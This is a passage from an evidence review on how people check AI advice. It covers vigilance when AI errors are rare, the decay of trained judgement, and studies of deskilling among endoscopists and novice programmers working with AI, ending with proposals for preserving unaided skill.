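| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers at work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. One would expect that to make them less careful, yet they missed fewer cancers. Laboratory studies of other rare targets have found similar results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

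These studies examined rare tumours and weapons rather than mistakes by an AI, but their findings plausibly extend to AI advice. An analyst who has just seen ten wrong recommendations in a 20-case test expects more and looks harder for them. Back at work, where the AI is wrong once in 50 cases, the same analyst has little reason to expect an error in the next case. The test score would then be closer to the analyst's best performance than to their usual performance at work.

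The remedy is to introduce errors slowly. A hospital could take old scans with known outcomes, pair some with wrong advice and some with right advice, and add them to the normal queue under invented names, as Evans and colleagues did. It would also have to keep the results out of official records, as they did. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, with one wrong recommendation in every 200, would see 20 in about two months. The airport system counted only hits, so its scores don't measure whether officers also stop too many harmless bags. Including scans with right advice would let the hospital measure the equivalent error, which is rejecting advice that is right.

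Inserted cases are better established as a way to measure vigilance than as a way to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them improved target detection no more than having two people check each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

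### How fast trained skills fade

Many courses end with a test on the same day, when people remember most. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how trained skills fade when people don't use them. The loss was 0.01 standard deviations immediately after training and 1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a normal curve, a loss of 1.4 puts the average person below about 92 per cent of those who have just finished the course. The loss was greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and greater for tasks that demand accuracy than for those that demand speed, which matters here because judging AI advice is cognitive and demands accuracy.

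Later work makes the rate of skill loss less certain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38. The loss was 0.08 within a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 over longer periods, but it didn't grow steadily with time. A larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, but it concerns skills that involve movement, so it is a weaker guide to reading scans or weighing reports.

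These analyses cover periods without use, but even an analyst who works with an AI every day may lose the ability to catch wrong advice. This takes different skills from accepting right advice, which the analyst practises often. If the AI is rarely wrong, or if nobody tells the analyst when it was, the analyst gets almost no practice at catching errors. A yearly refresher may come too late to maintain that ability, and only a delayed retest would show whether it had declined.

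### Courses in judgement with a later test

Some courses designed with intelligence analysis in mind have had such retests. These courses all trained judgement without AI, so the retests show how long lessons about reasoning can last, but not whether people continue to use AI advice well.

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested two kinds of training on biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. Some participants watched a 30-minute video that explained the biases and how to counter them. Others spent about an hour playing a detective game that prompted the same biases, then gave them feedback on how biased they had been and practice problems. The researchers retested participants after 8 weeks in one experiment and after 12 weeks in the other, which covered different biases. The table shows how much biased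 answers fell compared with a test before training.

| | Game: at once | Game: at retest | Video: at once | Video: at retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

Game players kept about three-quarters of their improvement. In the first experiment, they also improved on three forms of confirmation bias that the game hadn't taught. There was no untrained group, so repeated testing may account for part of every figure. About a fifth of the participants, who were mostly young adults from Pittsburgh, didn't return for the retest. The game's lead over the video is sounder evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two groups. That lead was clear after 8 weeks but could be due to chance after 12.

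Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise and name the biases. In the first experiment, the video raised scores from 35 to 69 out of 100, more than the game did, yet viewers gave more biased answers than players. Eight weeks later, the viewers' knowledge score had dropped to 51, but their answers were no more biased than just after training. Knowledge of a bias is evidently an unreliable guide to whether people avoid it, so a quiz on automation bias would be a poor substitute for a test in which analysts receive some wrong AI advice.

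The forecasting tournaments lasted much longer. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing teams, randomly assigned its volunteers to a course of less than an hour or to no course. Among other things, the course taught them to start from comparison classes, for example by finding out how often similar ceasefires have held before estimating how likely a new one is to hold. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were 10 to 12 per cent better than untrained forecasters' in the first two years, and 6 to 7 per cent better in the last two. In each nine-month tournament, the trained forecasters were ahead at the start and the end.

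That result is impressive for an hour of training, but it isn't a clean test of retention. Returning forecasters stayed in the same group, and the researchers revised the course every year. Participants also kept practising, making dozens of forecasts a year and seeing their scores. In the third year, the course gave returning forecasters a 9 per cent advantage and newcomers only 3 per cent, so the smaller benefit in later years doesn't prove that the lessons faded. The volunteers were mostly well-educated men with an interest in world affairs, and the analysis excluded anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer.

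A retest can still mislead if it reminds people of the course. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) avoided this with 290 graduate business students in France. The students played the detective game about confirmation bias and, at another time, worked on a case in one of their ordinary classes, without being told that the two were connected. In the case, which was modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, each student ran a racing team and had to decide whether to race despite the risk of engine failure. The story favoured racing, but two graphs, read together, showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

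In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8 per cent of students who had already played the training game chose to race, the worse option, compared with 72.2 per cent of those who hadn't yet played. Trained students were therefore 19 per cent less likely to race, which is the figure in the journal's current abstract. An earlier version gave 29 per cent, which doesn't fit the paper's results.

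The students chose their own training dates, so the groups weren't random, and those who trained early scored a little higher on a test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and found much the same effect. When they compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case, the gap was larger (48.0 against 72.7 per cent).

It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Among students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 56.8 per cent raced, compared with 63.2 per cent of the 57 who had trained six or seven weeks before. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and took this as a sign that the effect lasts. But the students with the longer gap weren't clearly better than untrained students either. They were 9 percentage points less likely to race, with an interval from 24 points less likely to about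 6 points more likely. The study is good evidence that a lesson can carry over to an unfamiliar problem within days, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect remains after six weeks, for which its evidence is weak.

### Retests of training in AI reliance

The evidence described so far on training people to use AI advice covers much shorter periods. The longest stated gap between such training and a test with the aid is one week, in the process-control experiment with 45 people. That experiment compared three kinds of training after the week, so it can't show how much of their training people had lost. Yan tested the trainee teachers after two weeks, but without AI. The lessons on an AI's weak spots, the practice with confidence scores and the half-hour of training on AI-generated images all ended with a test in the same session or straight after the training.

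None of those tests changed the AI to see whether the training still helped. Researchers could fill both gaps by extending an experiment like the one with traffic lights. They would bring the trained and untrained groups back after three months, then give half of each group the old AI and the other half a version with different weaknesses. If trained people still did better than untrained people with the old AI but worse with the new one, they would have retained what they learned but would need new training for the new version.

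## Loss of unaided skill after working with AI

Analysts mostly catch an AI's mistakes by reaching a different answer themselves, so the value of their checks depends on how well they can judge a case alone. In the earlier mammogram example, the radiologist was right on 80 of 100 images and disagreed with the AI on 26, including 8 of the 10 that the AI got wrong. If the radiologist's own accuracy fell to 60 per cent, they would disagree with the AI on 42 images, including only 6 of the 10 it got wrong. The AI would be right in 86 per cent of the disagreements, up from 69. The radiologist would then have good reason to defer to the AI more often, and would catch even fewer of its errors.

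Skill loss differs from automation bias because a lost skill does not return as soon as the AI is gone. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that automation bias ends at that point.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning the AI's mistakes

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) describes three ways an analyst can end up without a skill: deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of an ability the analyst once had, as when an experienced radiologist stops searching images thoroughly because the AI usually marks the important findings. Never-skilling happens to a resident who has always worked with the AI's marks and never learned to search. Mis-skilling happens when the analyst learns the AI's errors. For example,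 a resident who trains with a system that mistakes surgical scars for tumours may keep calling women with scars back for more tests after the hospital has replaced the system.

Researchers need different comparisons to detect deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling. They can detect deskilling by testing the same people before and after they work with AI. Novices improve with or without AI, so the same test would not reveal never-skilling, and researchers have to compare them with novices who learned without AI. Mis-skilling shows in the kind of mistakes people make when they work alone. There is little direct evidence on it, and the closest example so far is the experiment with the invented drug, where physicians came to believe in the AI's meaningless labels.

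Greengrass expects never-skilling to be worst on ambiguous cases. Trainees rely on the AI most when a case is unclear, so they get the least practice on those cases.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps in the bowel. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

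*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. From then on, the system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding the first 100 at each centre, when staff were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

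Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 per cent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. But the study was observational, and other things that changed that winter may have contributed to the drop.

A heavier workload may explain some of the apparent loss of skill. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The data include 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with and without AI. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The size of the increase is also doubtful, because each centre contributed between 197 and 201 colonoscopies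 to the first period, which looks more like a quota than a count of all its colonoscopies.

The patients may have differed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, and the researchers didn't know why 37 per cent of all patients had come for a colonoscopy. The detection rate with AI is also suspicious. It was 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent achieved without AI before it was introduced, although Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If endoscopists had become careless only when the AI was off, the rate with AI should have been above 28.4 per cent. Hurried inspections, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have lowered detection both with and without AI. The gap between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could also be due to chance.

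Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that AI had also weakened unaided performance in the trials and that the trials therefore exaggerated its benefit. A large American study gives some reason to doubt this. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI raised detection in an analysis of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' facilities, 42 with the devices and 97 without. Endoscopists at the 97 control facilities had no device there to grow used to, so lost skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

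Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, may explain why the rate fell furthest at the Polish centre where it had been highest, from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent. It doesn't easily explain the overall drop, since the rate fell at all four centres and they weren't chosen for having high rates. The rate fell much more among the five female endoscopists, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent could be due to chance. The study found no sign that endoscopists missed more of the advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, but these were rare in both periods.

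Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because endoscopists may have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks rather than lost their skill. Three months seems too short to erase an ability built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Such a habit might disappear quickly.

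Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI is withdrawn. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers, one of whom had also worked on the Polish study, measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

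| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 endoscopists) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval does not rule out a loss of about 5 points, which is not much smaller than the Polish one. AI hadn't helped them, so they may have given it little attention and had little to lose. The result for the inexperienced group is not evidence for or against never-skilling. Their last phase came about two years into the study, and no group learned entirely without AI, so we can't tell how much they would otherwise have improved.

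Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided work. A three-year study at a Japanese hospital, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, counts somewhat against that explanation. The hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so aided and unaided work continued side by side there too, but unaided detection did not decline. However, ordinary improvement over the three years could have hidden a loss.

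The Polish researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating when they replied to letters about it in December 2025. *Augmentation or erosion* also classes before-and-after comparisons of this kind as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect. One study found a drop and two didn't, so it remains uncertain whether AI deskills experienced endoscopists at all. The engineering students in the Berlin simulation diagnosed faults as well as before when they went back to manual work, but they had used the aid for only a few hours.

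### Programmers who learned with AI

The evidence on never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign novices to learn with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 regular Python programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that was able to write both correctly. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

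The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives the difference as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster, but all 26 of its members finished both programs, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone who later supervises an AI programmer will need. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest there because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

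The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
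| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These scores average 51 per cent, which would put the group without AI at about 66. People who used the AI to understand the code therefore learned about as much as people who had no AI, and those who handed over the work learned far less. But participants chose how to use the AI, and the groups are very small. Programmers who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway, so telling others to do the same may help less than the table suggests.

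Learning a software package in half an hour is also very different from learning to read scans over several years of residency. Participants took the quiz straight after the task, so the experiment can't show whether the AI users would have caught up with more practice.

### Why nobody may notice

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Clinicians may not easily notice when they have lost a skill.

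Macnamara and colleagues argue in a theoretical paper that people who work with AI may not notice their own skills declining. A surgeon who stops operating for a year knows that their skills are rusty, but one who operates every week with AI help sees one successful operation after another and has no occasion to find out which parts of the work they could still do alone. The paper cites a test of manual flying taken by pilots who had flown for years with a high degree of automation. They could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, but had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering what came next and recognising failed instruments. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to do more harm to skills than an autopilot does, because it takes over more of the thinking. As of 2024, they knew of no research that had tested this.

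Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how far performance with AI can mislead about unaided skill. They had 124 American graduates solve logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone again. Each puzzle asked for six objects in the right order, and participants with access could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal one object's correct position. The researchers used each person's speed in the middle phase to predict their speed in the last. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects a minute for people who had used the AI and too low by 0.15 for the others. These errors are modest, since people averaged between 3 and 4 objects a minute, but a supervisor who judged trainees by their aided work would overrate those who relied on the AI and underrate the rest.

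Learners may be partly aware of the problem. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI said they had learned more, and they had. But they were judging half an hour spent on something new. A gradual decline over several years would be harder to notice, so a hospital would do better to test unaided skill than to ask staff about it.

### Keeping the skill

The most common proposal for preserving unaided skill is regular work without AI. The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots use their manual skills periodically. In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call for scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and for hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. They see the Polish result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less time practising tasks the AI does reliably and turn to other parts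 of the job. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

Greengrass also proposes periodic checks without AI, and would not use records of clinicians' daily reasoning with the AI to judge their competence, so that they feel free to express doubt. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, suggest structured practice with and without AI for endoscopists early in their careers. They interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers often responded to every alert, while most of those late in their careers had stopped using the system. A single schedule for everyone would therefore waste time on people who already work unaided.

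None of these proposals is supported by a trial. The closest evidence on alternating aided and unaided work comes from the endoscopy research, and it is mixed. Nearly half of the colonoscopies in the Polish centres after AI arrived were unaided, and the detection rate still fell. The Japanese hospital also split its work evenly, but its rate did not fall. If the Polish drop was real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

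The missing element may be feedback. An endoscopist who misses a polyp on a day without AI usually never finds out. A radiologist could instead read a scan and record a judgement before opening the AI's marks, which would give practice in searching and some indication of what was missed. But the same routine of judging first made no clear difference to the trainee teachers' unaided judgement two weeks later.

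Unaided work also carries a risk for patients. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 points, switching it off for one colonoscopy in ten would leave adenomas undetected in about 8 more patients per 1,000. Practising on old scans with known outcomes avoids that risk and provides feedback. Trainers would still have to make sure that people work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

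Another approach is to keep the AI but have it reveal less. Wu and colleagues tested a simple version by varying the price of each hint. Between the first phase and the last, people with no AI gained 1.95 correct objects a minute, people with expensive hints 1.66 and people with cheap hints 1.32. This order is consistent with easy help hindering learning, but even the largest difference is weak evidence. The groups differed more clearly in how long they took in the final phase, when all were equally accurate. People who had been given cheap hints needed 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those given expensive hints and 92 for those given none. How long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help also predicted their improvement, but the number of hints they took did not.

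AI can also help people learn. Wu and colleagues cite research in which AI helped by supporting learners' understanding instead of letting them bypass the task, and a chess study in which the effect depended on whether the AI prescribed moves or directed players' attention. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment in high-school mathematics; according to the title of that study, generative AI "without guardrails" can harm learning. An AI that marks polyps should in principle teach novices what to look for, and Pedersen and colleagues expected the gain to last after the AI was removed. Almost none of it remained after they accounted for which endoscopists had done the colonoscopies in each phase.

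Dunham (2026), in *AI can solve the problem. But what happens to the manager?*, describes a theory by Dirk Lindebaum and co-authors that managers' judgement declines when time pressure pushes them to take an AI's quick answer, and improves when they know they will have to account for the decision. Nobody seems to have tested this on analysts. Many radiologists face both conditions, since they sign every report and have a queue of scans waiting.

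### When a lost skill no longer matters

Some skills are not worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery. Macnamara and colleagues likewise accept that people may not need to keep up a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task in almost all circumstances.

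Losing unaided skill matters little when nobody expects the human to catch the AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial of a system that checks people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reviewing each result. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. A clinic that uses such a system this way loses little if its staff can't read the images. Someone still has to check whether the system gets worse after an update, but a small team can do that using cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

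An AI being more accurate than the analyst is not enough to justify dropping the analyst's check. In the mammogram example, the radiologist is less accurate than the AI but could in principle correct 8 of its 10 errors. If the AI were right on 99 mammograms in 100, the same radiologist would be right in only about 1 in 26 disagreements, and overruling the AI would usually do harm. A hospital could then reasonably stop asking radiologists to check each result, unless they know something about the patient that the AI does not. But it can't sensibly rely on a radiologist's signature to protect against AI errors while letting the radiologist's skill at reading mammograms lapse.

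Hospitals may also need people who can work without AI when it is unavailable or when a new disease appears that it wasn't trained on. How much unaided skill they need depends on how long the work can wait. If the system fails for a day, a screening mammogram can be read the next day, but a scan for a suspected stroke has to be read immediately.
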